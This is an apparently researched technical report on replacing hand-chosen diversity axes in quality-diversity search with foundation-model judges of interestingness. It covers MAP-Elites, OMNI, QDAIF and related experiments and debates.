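# Foundation-model judgments of interestingness in place of hand-chosen diversity axes

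## Why a search for variety needs someone to say which differences matter

A search algorithm is a program that tries solutions to a problem from a large set of possibilities, scores them and keeps the good ones. Chemists use such programs to look for drug molecules, and engineers use them to look for cheaper or stronger designs. Most search algorithms return a single best solution, but quality-diversity search returns a collection of many solutions that all do the job well and differ from one another. A robot with a hundred ways of walking can switch to another when a leg breaks, and a reader may prefer a choice of twenty decent stories to one.

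Before a program can search for solutions that differ, somebody has to say which differences count. Two robots, for example, can differ in height, colour, number of screws and many other ways. Researchers have mostly made this decision by hand, choosing a few measured properties along which the solutions must vary. Such a property is called a diversity axis, or a behaviour descriptor in the technical literature. Since 2023, several groups have passed the decision to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad human-made data, such as web text or captioned images, and then used for many tasks. In this report, a judge is a foundation model that scores or selects what a search produces.

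### MAP-Elites, with five robots

The best-known quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in full. The user first picks a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and then a few axes, such as its height, its weight and the energy it uses per metre. The program cuts each axis into intervals, so that the axes together form a grid. The grid and the designs stored in it make up the archive. After placing some random designs in their cells, the program repeats a short loop:

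1. Pick a filled cell at random and take the design in it as the parent.
2. Make a copy of the parent with a random change (a mutation).
3. Simulate the copy, and record its performance and its position on each axis.
4. Look up the cell for that position. If the cell is empty, the copy goes in. If it is full, the better performer of the two stays and the program discards the other.

Designs therefore compete only with designs of their own kind. A slow, heavy robot keeps its place until the search finds a faster heavy robot, no matter how fast the light ones get. Mouret and Clune compare this to nature, where butterflies survive even though bears are stronger.

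Suppose two users sort the same five imaginary robots into cells, with speed as the measure of performance. One chooses height and mass as axes, splitting height at 1 metre and mass at 20 kilograms, which makes four cells. The other chooses gait (walking or hopping) and energy use (low or high), which also makes four.

| Robot | Height | Mass | Gait | Energy use | Speed | Height and mass as axes | Gait and energy as axes |
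|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 m | 8 kg | walks | low | 1.2 m/s | kept | kept |
| B | 0.6 m | 10 kg | hops | low | 0.9 m/s | discarded | kept |
| C | 0.7 m | 40 kg | walks | high | 0.6 m/s | kept | discarded |
| D | 1.6 m | 12 kg | walks | high | 1.5 m/s | kept | kept |
| E | 1.5 m | 60 kg | walks | low | 0.8 m/s | kept | discarded |

If the axes are height and mass, A and B fall into the same cell (short and light). The search keeps A because it is faster and discards B, the only hopping robot in the set. Using gait and energy as the axes instead would keep B but discard the two heavy robots.

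Suppose the program now picks D as a parent and makes a copy, F, with thicker legs. F stands 1.6 metres tall, weighs 25 kilograms, walks, uses a lot of energy and moves at 1.0 metre per second. For the first user, F is tall and heavy, so it competes with E and replaces it, even though F is slower than D. For the second user, F belongs in D's cell, and the program discards it because it is slower. Since every later design descends from something in the archive, the axes affect what the search can reach next as well as what it returns at the end. Cully (2019) writes in *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* that the choice of descriptor "completely changes the solution types that the algorithm derives".

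Where do axes come from in practice? In one of Mouret and Clune's own experiments they came from a disappointment. An earlier project on simulated soft robots had allowed four materials, one of them stiff like bone, and the robots that evolved hardly ever contained any bone. Clune and the other researchers on that project had tried many settings to change this, without much success. They had also wanted to see bodies of different sizes. So Mouret and Clune made the share of bone one axis and the share of the available space that the body fills the other, cut the plane into 128 by 128 cells, and scored each robot by the distance it covered in ten simulated seconds. Among robots that filled about three quarters of the space, a single run produced a whole range, from a quick, flexible two-legged thing rather like a rabbit, with about 10% bone, to a slow one with a massive shell, rather like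 a turtle. The single best robot was not significantly faster than the best from an ordinary evolutionary search. The gain was in the variety, and it was variety in the two respects that the researchers had asked for. (Mouret and Clune present these results as preliminary, from a partly finished set of runs.)

The grid also involves a smaller, less visible decision about how to divide each axis. MAP-Elites usually uses equal intervals. Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, trace this to an intuition that all parts of the space are equally interesting, which isn't guaranteed to be true.

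### Why people choose the axes by hand

A search can't avoid choosing axes by measuring every difference, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of axes. With ten intervals per axis, three axes give a thousand cells and ten axes give ten billion. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) gives this growth as the reason quality-diversity algorithms need a short list of axes.

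Asking for differences in the raw description of a design, such as the numerical weights of the neural network that controls a robot, doesn't help either. Thousands of different networks can make a robot fall over in the same way. For this reason, *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), a paper on algorithms that would generate AI automatically, recommends defining "a behavior space in which diversity is interesting" and searching for differences there. The advice is sound, but a person still has to decide what counts as interesting.

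For walking robots, the usual axes are patterns of foot contact, which separate walking from hopping and jumping. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis call dependence on hand-made axes a fundamental limitation of the field, because it requires expert knowledge and restricts the search to kinds of variety the expert thought of beforehand. Their program derives axes automatically. It records how often each controller visits each combination of situation and action, then looks for the few directions in which the controllers in the archive vary most, giving more weight to better performers. Cully's earlier method, AURORA, compresses a robot's sensor recordings into a couple of numbers, uses those numbers as axes and recomputes them as the archive grows. In two simulated tasks, throwing a projectile and pushing a puck, AURORA's collections were at least as diverse as those from hand-made axes.

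These methods save a good deal of labour, but they find the direction in which the data happen to vary, and a large variation can be one that nobody cares about. Someone also still chooses which sensors to record. Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, object that learned axes take no explicit account of the task and are hard to explain afterwards. They also describe the usual alternative, in which an expert writes the axes for each new skill by trial and error.

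Garrabé and colleagues' solution is to have a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, propose many candidate axes from a plain description of the task. On four simulated jobs, among them grasping a mug and turning on a tap, the resulting collections beat those from axes that the researchers had written. Yet to check whether the variety was real, they measured it along the hand-written axes, such as the point where the gripper first touches the mug, so people still chose which differences counted in the test, though no longer in the search. In most of the field, people still choose the axes for the search as well. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) speeds up the search with a pretrained model of robot behaviour, but it follows standard practice in assuming that someone supplies both the reward and the axes.

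### Formulas for novelty and for learning

Novelty search drops the grid and rewards newness itself. It scores each solution by its average distance from its nearest neighbours among the behaviours found so far, so solutions in empty regions score highest. This works well for robots in a maze, where distance is measured between their final positions. But the user still has to define the distance, which *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls the most challenging part of the method. The same paper reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains.

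A search for variety gets lost because there are always more trivial differences to find. If a program scored stories by the number of words they do not share, it could keep earning credit by renaming the hero. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which presents one of the first systems to use a language model to judge tasks, treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The problem persists with recent language models. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), on training such models to give more varied answers, warns that rewarding diversity alone encourages irrelevant, malformed, wordy or superficially different responses, so it gives the diversity reward only to answers above a quality threshold. The threshold keeps out bad answers, but the distance measure the designers choose still determines which differences count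 among the good ones.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) review the main alternative formulas in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, and these fail in other ways. Counting how often a program has encountered something before requires a rule for when two things are the same, and choosing that rule means choosing axes again. Rewarding a program for finding whatever it predicts badly leads to the "noisy TV" problem, in which the program stays in front of a screen of static that it can never predict or learn from.

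The usual remedy for the noisy TV is learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task. If an agent used to open a door in 20% of its attempts and now opens it in 50%, its learning progress is high, and a training program would give it more doors. Tasks it always completes or always fails show no change, so the program stops assigning them. Ideally, one would measure future improvement, but as *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) explains, nobody can observe it in advance, so most methods estimate it from the recent past. Some also count falling success, so that the agent goes back to skills it is losing.

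Measuring learning progress is a good way to find tasks of the right difficulty, but it cannot identify which tasks are worth learning, because it uses only the agent's successes and failures. If an agent improves equally fast at setting a table and at moving one fork a centimetre to the left, the two tasks get the same score. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent stuck indefinitely on rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so it would score well on both novelty and learning progress. More data would not help, because success rates do not measure whether anyone needs the forks moved.

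Herrmann and Schmidhuber also object that learning progress and similar measures assess what a system has learned only after it has done the work, whereas a search has to decide beforehand where to direct its effort. They propose predicting future progress from past progress, and they prove, for an abstract model of data compression, that the chance of another breakthrough shrinks exponentially with the time since the last one. A system can use this result to decide when to give up on something, but not to decide which differences matter. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning, concludes that a general formula for interestingness and difficulty is still an open question, and names foundation models as a promising substitute where human background knowledge matters.

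### Open-ended search and its observer

The problem is sharpest in open-ended search, which has no final goal and is meant to keep producing new things for as long as it runs. Mouret and Clune acknowledge that MAP-Elites is not open-ended, because a grid with fixed axes never gains new types of cell. In a commonly cited definition, *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended for a given observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer.

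Both words have exact meanings here. The observer watches the products arrive one by one and tries to predict later ones. ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products, and E denotes an average over chance.

- The system is novel if, for every t and every T after t, there is a still later product T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict lies further ahead.
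- The system is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. A longer history always makes a given product easier to predict.

A television showing pure static is learnable but not novel, because the observer soon learns the odds for every pixel and the static never becomes harder to predict after that. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels is novel but not learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues illustrate the role of the observer with a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse may find each design new but can learn nothing from it, while an alien that has mastered aeronautics understands every design and finds none of them new. The machine is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs new and can learn from them.

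So far the definition does not specify what is interesting. Hughes and colleagues put that in the observer's choice of ℓ, the measure of error. For example, a research student reading a stack of papers attends to the methods and ignores the fonts, so ℓ counts errors about methods but not about fonts. The mathematics would work equally well for an observer who cared mainly about fonts, so someone must still choose which features the observer should care about predicting, which is another way of choosing the axes.

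Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They propose counting useful information instead. Their "bit-equivalent" of a level of expected reward is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose actions that earn that much. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep the bit-equivalent of its expected reward growing at least in proportion to time. A slot machine with a fixed number of arms fails the test, because identifying one of N arms takes at most log N units of information, however long the game lasts. The definition excludes pointless novelty only relative to a reward, which has to be supplied separately, and even a reward for moving forks could meet it.

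Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers for practical purposes. They warn that in a domain as broad as all of mathematics or all proteins, an open-ended system may end up producing obscure theorems and useless proteins. Because people cannot check millions of candidates, they suggest a "proxy observer", a component of the system that steers it toward what human observers would find new and learnable. Earlier systems used simple error statistics for this. Hughes and colleagues argue that a foundation model could do better, because people constantly write about what they find exciting or dull, and a model trained on their writing has learned those reactions from it. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument and call a model used this way a model of interestingness.

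Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this has worked in practice but doubt that it will extend much further. An AI system may not learn from the same things as a human, because it learns differently and already knows different things. Language models also have no special insight into what they themselves are about to learn, and it is unclear whether they could tell a promising path from a dead end in fields that no human has explored. The objection is strongest when the purpose of the search is to train the machine. If the purpose is to give people theorems or medicines they want, human interest is part of the goal, and a judge with wholly alien interests would do worse. The worry about unexplored fields applies in both cases.

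### What a judge may bring with it

Relying on a human sense of what is interesting creates a particular problem for science-only AI, a family of proposals in AI safety. Developers would train and use such a system only on science, engineering or mathematics, with as little information about people as possible, chiefly so that it would be less able to deceive or manipulate them. To make discoveries on its own, the system would have to choose among endless possible problems, including obscure theorems and useless proteins. The obvious remedy is a judge that has learned from human writing, but that is the material the developers meant to keep out. Whether using such a judge defeats the purpose depends on what it supplies, and "a human sense of what is interesting" can refer to several things that a judge could supply separately.

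**Human taste** is a ranking of outputs that matches what people single out, whatever their reasons. *A Matter of Interest* (2025), a study of how people and language models rate mathematics problems, lists reasons someone might give for liking a problem: an elegant solution, a surprising result, a simple statement, or ideas that may help with other problems. A program could match such preferences without any information about the people who hold them. For example, if mathematicians happened to favour theorems with short statements and long proofs, a formula that compared the two lengths would have some human taste.

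**Human purposes** are the ends, such as curing a disease, for which people value an output. Mouret and Clune suggest a search for drugs in which performance is a molecule's efficacy and the axes are its size, its cost and how quickly it spoils. These choices all reflect what patients and manufacturers need, but the search program handles only chemistry and prices. Purpose can also differ from taste, since people may value an ugly molecule because it cures them or find a theorem beautiful even though it has no use.

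**A human model** is knowledge inside a system that lets it predict what people believe, want or will do. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), an essay that urges caution about giving advanced AI such knowledge, uses the example of a highly accurate model of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. The essay distinguishes what people want on reflection from what looks good to them with limited information and time, and associates human models with the latter. Of the three, human models are what science-only AI is meant to exclude. A system can have more or less of a human model. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even a task as abstract as solving puzzles contains some information about the people who designed the puzzles.

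The distinction affects what counts as evidence. If a judge's rankings agree with those of human raters, that is evidence of taste, but it doesn't show how the judge arrives at its rankings. A language model told to judge what a human would find interesting has to predict how people would react, so it probably draws on a model of humans even when it is ranking equations. A purpose, however, often enters through the task description or the performance score, before any judge is involved.

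Each system below therefore raises two questions: whether its judge supplies human taste, human purposes, a human model or some mixture, and what its designers still chose by hand. The second question matters because writing the prompt, picking the examples, setting the threshold or building the simulated world already does much to determine which differences count.

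## OMNI: a language model removes boring tasks from a curriculum

Zhang and colleagues built OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) to keep an agent from repeatedly practising boring tasks, such as rearranging forks. The agent learns by trial and error. When it succeeds at a task, it receives a reward, and training makes the successful actions more likely. OMNI controls only the curriculum, which is the mix of tasks the agent practises. It uses learning progress to find tasks that the agent is ready to learn, and a language model to pick out the ones that people would find interesting. The agent hardly ever practises the rest.

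### How OMNI picks a task

One of OMNI's test environments is Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft, where the tasks include collecting coal and making an iron pickaxe. At regular intervals the program measures the agent's success rate p on every task and updates two moving averages, a fast one (F) and a slow one (S):

- F becomes αp + (1 − α)F
- S becomes αF + (1 − α)S

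The constant α is small (0.1 in Crafter), so F follows the latest success rates with a short delay and S follows F with a longer one. F is higher than S while the agent is improving, and S catches up once the agent stops improving. The gap therefore measures learning progress. OMNI uses the absolute value of the gap, so a falling success rate also counts as learning progress.

Before taking the gap, the program passes both averages through a function that stretches differences near zero:

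f(x) = 0.9x / (x + 0.1(1 − 2x))

If F is 5% and S is 2%, the function turns them into 0.321 and 0.155, a gap of 0.166. If F is 95% and S is 92%, it gives 0.994 and 0.990, a gap of about 0.004. The same three-point improvement counts more than forty times as much on the hard task, so the agent's first few successes at a new task lead to a lot of practice on it. The program then converts the gaps into sampling weights, giving most of the weight to the tasks with the largest gaps.

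So far this is an ordinary learning-progress curriculum, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from earlier work on Minecraft. Their own addition is the judge. They used GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that were strong in 2023 and are now several generations old. The prompt describes the environment and the form its tasks take, lists tasks the agent already does well, and lists other tasks for the model to sort. It also states the goal, which is for the agent "to learn as many interestingly different skills as possible", and gives a few worked examples of the sorting. (Researchers call this a few-shot prompt.)

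The list of mastered tasks matters because a task is boring only in relation to what the agent can already do. Collecting two pieces of wood is a reasonable goal for an agent that has never picked up any. The program therefore starts with the task the agent succeeds at most often, has the model mark the tasks that are boring given that skill, and works down the list in the same way. It multiplies the sampling weight of every task marked as boring by 0.001 and leaves the other weights unchanged.

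Suppose an agent is making equal progress on ten tasks: collecting one piece of coal, two pieces, and so on up to ten. With learning progress alone, each task gets 10% of the practice. If the language model labels the first task interesting and the other nine boring, the first keeps a weight of 1 and each of the others gets a weight of 0.001. The first task's share of practice rises to 1/1.009, or about 99%, and each of the others falls to about 0.1%.

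Because the multiplier isn't zero, a task that the model wrongly rejects still comes up occasionally. But the multiplier also limits how many boring tasks the filter can handle. If there were a thousand rejected variants for every interesting task, all equally learnable, they would together take up half the practice. With an endless list of tasks, weighting alone would fail, and the program would have to use the model's judgments earlier, when deciding which tasks to create.

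### Three experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with choosing tasks by learning progress alone and with uniform sampling, which gives every task the same chance of being chosen. The numbers are counts of tasks learned.

| Environment | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

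BabyAI is a grid of simple rooms in which an agent follows short English instructions, such as picking up a ball of a certain colour. AI2-THOR is a three-dimensional simulation of household rooms. In the kitchen experiment, the language model kept proposing new tasks instead of drawing from a fixed list, and it wrote short programs to check whether the agent had completed them. Zhang and colleagues' later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), goes further by having the model write whole environments as code.

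The gap between 4 and 82 in Crafter overstates the judge's importance. *Syllabus* (Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a software library that includes a new implementation of OMNI, reports that the task list contains 15 main tasks, 90 repeats such as "collect 8 coal", and 1,024 impossible tasks that serve as distractions. Uniform sampling therefore devotes about 91% of practice to impossible tasks. Learning progress corrects this without a language model, since the success rate on an impossible task never changes. Adding the judge to learning progress raised the result from 55 to 82, a gain of about half. In BabyAI the judge doubled the number of tasks learned, though from a very low base.

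### What counted as boring

Such a test requires knowing which tasks are boring, so Zhang and colleagues labeled 15 tasks interesting and made the boring ones from them, as repeats (the same task done more times), compounds (two tasks joined together) or synonyms (the same task in other words). They also ran OMNI with an oracle, a stand-in for a perfect judge that applied labels of this kind. OMNI did about as well with the language model as with the oracle.

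GPT-3 and GPT-4 did nearly as well as possible on this test. But the test measured whether the models agreed with the designers about which tasks were redundant, and redundancy is a fairly small part of how people judge what matters. A person can see that "collect 8 coal" adds little to "collect 1 coal" without deciding whether coal is worth having. A program that compared the wording of the tasks could also catch many of the repeats, although it would need some knowledge of English to recognize synonyms. The prompt also pushed the models toward the designers' answer, because it asked for skills that differ and showed worked examples of the choice.

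A harder test would use distinct, equally learnable tasks that people value very differently, such as building a shelter and laying stones in a row. The Crafter experiment had no such pairs. Its 15 interesting tasks are milestones of the game, like placing a furnace or making an iron sword, so the game's designers and the people who picked the tasks had already decided what was worth doing.

The scoring raises another difficulty. Only 15 tasks on the list were interesting, so at least 67 of the 82 that OMNI's agent learned must have been tasks the researchers called boring. Practice at collecting one piece of coal evidently carries over to collecting several. This is a good reason to skip the repeats, and it means the judge was useful because it predicted which tasks the agent would learn without training on them, which has little to do with taste.

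### A formula that makes the judge unnecessary

Sullivan and colleagues reran the Crafter experiment with their own implementation and reproduced the original success rates throughout training, for both OMNI and learning progress alone. They then tried replacing learning progress with a simpler score for each task, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, falls to 0.09 at a 90% success rate, and is zero when the agent always or never completes the task.

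In Crafter, this formula did significantly better than learning progress. Sullivan and colleagues also tried adding OMNI's filter to it, but the filter brought no benefit in either of the two versions they tested. They don't explain why. One possibility is that an agent good at a main task soon becomes good at its repeats, so p(1 − p) drops toward zero and removes them anyway. If so, the language model in OMNI was partly making up for a weakness in the formula it was paired with. This evidence comes from only one environment, with an unusually tidy chain of tasks in which each tool makes the next task possible, but OMNI's best-known result comes from the same environment.

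Sullivan and colleagues also tested other curriculum methods in three more games, including the dungeon game NetHack, but could not use OMNI there because the tasks were random seeds or maps. A language model cannot tell whether level 48,213 is more interesting than level 48,214. OMNI requires tasks that someone has described in words, and those descriptions already reflect what people notice in the game.

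### Have models absorbed human notions of interestingness?

OMNI is based on the claim that a model trained on human writing has learned people's sense of what is interesting. Zhang and colleagues add that people easily judge cases where formulas for interestingness fail. People can't write down the rule they use, but a model can imitate their judgments without being given the rule.

The argument against formulas is convincing, but it doesn't establish the claim about what models have absorbed. That claim is empirical, and the OMNI experiments barely test it because they compare the model with the designers' labels and with other curricula. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) raises this objection to a whole line of systems that take judgments of interestingness from a foundation model without checking them against what people select.

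Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, directly compared how language models and humans choose goals. They used data from 175 people who had played a game about brewing potions. On each turn, a player chose one of six potions as a goal and tried a sequence of two or four ingredients, and the game showed whether the recipe was right. Some potions shared a hidden structure, so solving one helped with another. After a short practice stage, players could choose any goal on each of 144 turns. They then took a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others. Nobody had told the players about the test or offered them anything for learning the recipes, so their reason for learning was mostly interest.

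GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur (a language model trained further on data from psychology experiments) each played a text version 50 times. The people explored gradually, mastered more of the potions over time, and differed a lot from one another. Most of the models either found one recipe that worked and kept making it, or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were much alike. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as if they were the university students in the original study, helped only a little. The main findings also held when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words, and when a later model, GPT-5.4, played the same on-screen version as the people.

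OMNI's judge is meant to prevent behaviour like brewing a known potion again and again. The potion result is still compatible with OMNI's approach because the two set-ups ask for different things. OMNI prompts the model to help someone else acquire varied skills and to sort a list. The potion game gives the model a free choice and no reason to prefer learning to winning. A model might describe human interests well and still not act on them. The study therefore doesn't rule out OMNI's use of the model as a sorter, but it is evidence against the broader idea that models acquire human curiosity from their training data and will show it whenever they pick their own goals. Since repeated runs differed so little, a single model judging many searches could also steer them all in much the same direction, whereas 175 people would have chosen more varied directions.

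### When the search optimises against the judge

Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to their own method. A model of interestingness is also a measure, so a search that optimizes for it hard enough should eventually find uninteresting things that the model judges interesting.

The Crafter and BabyAI experiments applied almost no pressure of this kind. The designers fixed the list of tasks in advance, and the agent earned its reward for completing tasks, regardless of the judge's verdicts. The pressure grows when a program generates huge numbers of candidates and keeps the ones the judge passes. A judge that passes every interesting task and wrongly passes one dull task in a thousand would probably make no mistakes on a list of 100 interesting tasks and 100 dull ones. If the list had a million dull tasks instead, the judge would pass about 1,000 of them, and over 90% of its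 selections would be errors. A generator that learns from the judge's verdicts would make this worse, because it would learn to produce the kinds of dull tasks that the judge wrongly passes. Bradley and colleagues measured such exploitation in QDAIF, a text-writing system that the next section describes.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose to keep asking people what they find interesting in the search's recent output. Developers would update the judge with the answers and continue the search until the judge started to fail again. They call this open-endedness with human feedback, by analogy with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method in which people compare a chatbot's answers and developers train the model toward the ones people prefer.

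This seems a sensible fix, since it gathers new judgments where the old ones have stopped working. It also implies that the notions absorbed in training are only a starting point. People have to stay involved for as long as the search runs and be able to tell whether its products are interesting, which gets harder as the products become less like anything they know. Each round also gives the judge more information about what people approve of, so a judge that began with general knowledge of human writing would gradually acquire a more detailed human model, built from the reactions of the particular people who rate its output.

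### Later systems with the same kind of filter

*SENSEI* (2025) keeps the same basic design. A model that handles both images and text judges which situations look interesting, and its judgments guide a simulated robot's exploration. For one set of tests, at a desk with a drawer, a sliding cabinet and some blocks, the researchers also wrote an oracle by hand to show how well the method could do with a judge that made no random errors. The oracle calls a situation interesting if, for example, an object is moving, the drawer is open, or the gripper is almost touching a block. The researchers say these rules essentially cover the tasks that the environment's designers had defined, so the ideal judge, as in OMNI, is one that agrees with the designers about a list of tasks.

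Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, apply the filter to tasks for language models. Their system, AC/DC, grows two archives, one of small language models and one of questions to test them. It makes new models by merging the weights of old ones and adding noise, while a larger model writes new questions by varying old ones. For each new question, the program uses embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together) to find the three most similar questions in the archive. A judge model decides whether the new question is interestingly different from those three. A separate check removes any question that none of the models can answer; OMNI uses learning progress for this.

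Dai and colleagues measure success by coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Groups of eight evolved models covered about 10 percentage points more, on average, than a single large model from the same family. Most of that advantage comes from having eight attempts. When one ordinary small model also answered eight times, the evolved groups' average lead over it was about 2 points. These results are for the whole system, so they provide little evidence about how much the novelty judge contributed.

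Perhaps the most interesting successor drops the word "interesting" altogether. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* objects that OMNI and similar methods ask whether each task is valuable in itself and ignore how practice on one task affects learning on others. The new method has a language model estimate, before training starts, how much learning each task would help with each other task. The estimates form a network of links with strengths between 0 and 1. A task's downstream value is the sum, over the unsolved tasks it leads to, of each task's importance times the strength of the best path to it. The program then sets priorities roughly as follows, where c is a constant:

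priority = learning progress × (importance + c × downstream value)

A second set of estimates covers tasks the agent has never succeeded at, so there is no learning progress to measure. For these tasks, the language model names other skills that would show the agent is ready to try them.

The tests used 256 goals in Craftax, a larger environment related to Crafter. When placing a furnace was the only target, the agent ended with a 79% success rate, compared with 0% for learning progress without the language model. The rates were 44% and 2% for reaching the dungeon, and 17% and 0% for gathering 64 pieces of wood. Practising only the target failed completely. As a check, the researchers shuffled the task names in the network. Some of the benefit remained, but in the successful furnace and dungeon runs, the shuffled network still happened to give a lot of credit to a real prerequisite, such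 as getting a wooden pickaxe.

The gains were smaller when all 256 goals counted equally. An agent that could use its learned skills as ready-made routines reached an average success rate of 31.3%, compared with 25.5% without the language model. An agent limited to basic moves learned somewhat faster at first but finished at about the same level. The experiments did not include an OMNI-style filter, so they don't show which question is better to ask.

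The change of question still matters, because whether a wooden pickaxe helps an agent get to a furnace is a fact about the game and the learner that a researcher could check by experiment. The prompt describes the learner and its training set-up, which partly addresses Herrmann and Schmidhuber's worry that a machine may not learn from the same things as a person. The model presumably learned about pickaxes from what people have written about similar games, but the method uses that knowledge to predict the agent's learning, not what people would enjoy or admire. Human purposes enter separately, through the importance the researchers assign to each goal.

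## QDAIF: a language model measures variety along axes that people name

OMNI has a language model decide which tasks are worth practising, but in QDAIF (Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback) people choose the axes of variety, such as horror to romance, and a language model estimates where each new text falls on them. The rest of the system is MAP-Elites, which needs these estimates to sort texts into its grid. A robot's height can be computed in a simulator, but nobody has a formula for how frightening a story is. Bradley and colleagues tried the system on opinions about eating vegetables, very short stories about a spy and a politician, and poems.

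### How a story reaches its cell

The story experiments use two language models from the company Aleph Alpha. A smaller one writes the stories, and a larger one, with extra training in following instructions, acts as the judge. A run goes like this:

1. The researchers write three example stories by hand, called seeds. The writing model sees them in its prompt and produces the first stories for the archive.
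2. To make a new story, the program picks three stories from the archive and lists them in a prompt as random examples of a fantasy story about a suspicious spy and a rich politician. The writing model continues the list with another story, which usually resembles the ones before it. This step replaces the random mutation of ordinary MAP-Elites.
3. The judge receives the new story with a question about quality: is this a high-quality short story with both characters, a good flow and an interesting plot, and without repeated sentences, titles or web addresses? The possible answers are "yes" and "no".
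4. The judge receives a second question, about genre, with "horror" and "romance" as the possible answers.
5. The program looks up the cell for the story's position between horror and romance, and keeps or discards the story by the usual MAP-Elites rule.

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, so the program can measure how strongly the judge favors an answer. It compares the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. For example, if "yes" is 49 times as probable as "no", it has 98% of their combined probability, so the score is 0.98. The same comparison between "horror" and "romance" gives the position on the axis, where 0 means certain horror and 1 means certain romance.

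MAP-Elites would normally divide this axis into 20 equal cells, each 0.05 wide. Bradley and colleagues noticed that the judge's confidence does not change in proportion to the differences a reader sees, so they made the cells narrow at the ends and wide in the middle. The last cell runs from 0.995 to 1, while the two middle cells run from 0.2 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.8.

One story in the archive after 1,900 iterations is about a spy called Nora and a rich politician called Harry, who are secretly in love. The judge gave it a quality score of 0.99 and a probability above 99.5% of being a romance, which put it in the last cell. Another story, in which Harry and Nora are only trying to uncover each other's secrets, was four cells away, in the cell for probabilities between 97% and 98%. The love story may well descend from it. With cells of equal size, both stories would have been in the top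 cell, and the program would have kept only one.

It is harder to say whether uneven cells are better in general. The usual measure is the quality-diversity score, which adds up the quality of the best text in every cell and so has a maximum of 20 here. Uneven cells raised this score for the opinions but lowered it for the horror and romance stories. However, people had to read the stories to notice that equal cells gave less variety despite the higher score. Bradley and colleagues show five stories from across the equal-cell archive, and in four of them a spy steals jewels from a politician's mansion and comes back later for money. The politician is called Louis in one, Smith in another and Jones in the other two. With uneven cells, the stories range from a plot to cook a politician's organs to Nora's love letter.

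### What human readers thought

Bradley and colleagues ran QDAIF five times on each kind of text, with different random seeds and 2,000 iterations per run. QDAIF got significantly higher quality-diversity scores than four simpler methods. But the judge that steered the search also calculated those scores, so people had to check them.

Six raters, who were co-authors of the paper and selected colleagues, read texts without knowing which method produced them. Two raters read each text, scored its quality from 1 to 5 and put it in a category, such as horror, romance or neither. The human quality-diversity score for a set of texts is the sum of the average quality in each category that a rater found there, scaled so that a perfect set gets 1.

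| Method | Human quality-diversity score | Average quality | Raters agree with judge | Raters agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.900 | 0.833 | 0.800 |
| Fixed prompt with the three seeds | 0.767 | 4.133 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| Same prompt, seeds shuffled | 0.696 | 3.500 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Search for quality alone | 0.650 | 3.533 | 0.633 | 0.733 |
| Examples from a growing pool, unselected | 0.606 | 3.300 | 0.733 | 0.600 |

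The fixed prompt involves no search. The writing model sees the same three seeds every time and produces another text. By human ratings it did as well as QDAIF on average, with a negligible gap of 0.005. Each row covers only 15 texts, so the 0.800 in the first row means that two raters agreed on 12 of them. QDAIF did better on the stories, with 0.767 against 0.650 for genre and 0.933 against 0.650 for happy and tragic endings, but on the opinions it got 0.617 and the fixed prompt got a perfect 1.

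The study supports the judge's measurements better than it supports the search. Across all the texts, including those from other versions of the system, the judge agreed with a rater's label 73% of the time, as often as the two raters agreed with each other. When both raters chose the same label and it wasn't "neither", the judge matched them 95% of the time. So the model can place a text on an axis about as reliably as a person can, at least for simple opposites like these. However, the raters belonged to the project or knew people who did, and they might not label stories or rate quality as ordinary readers would.

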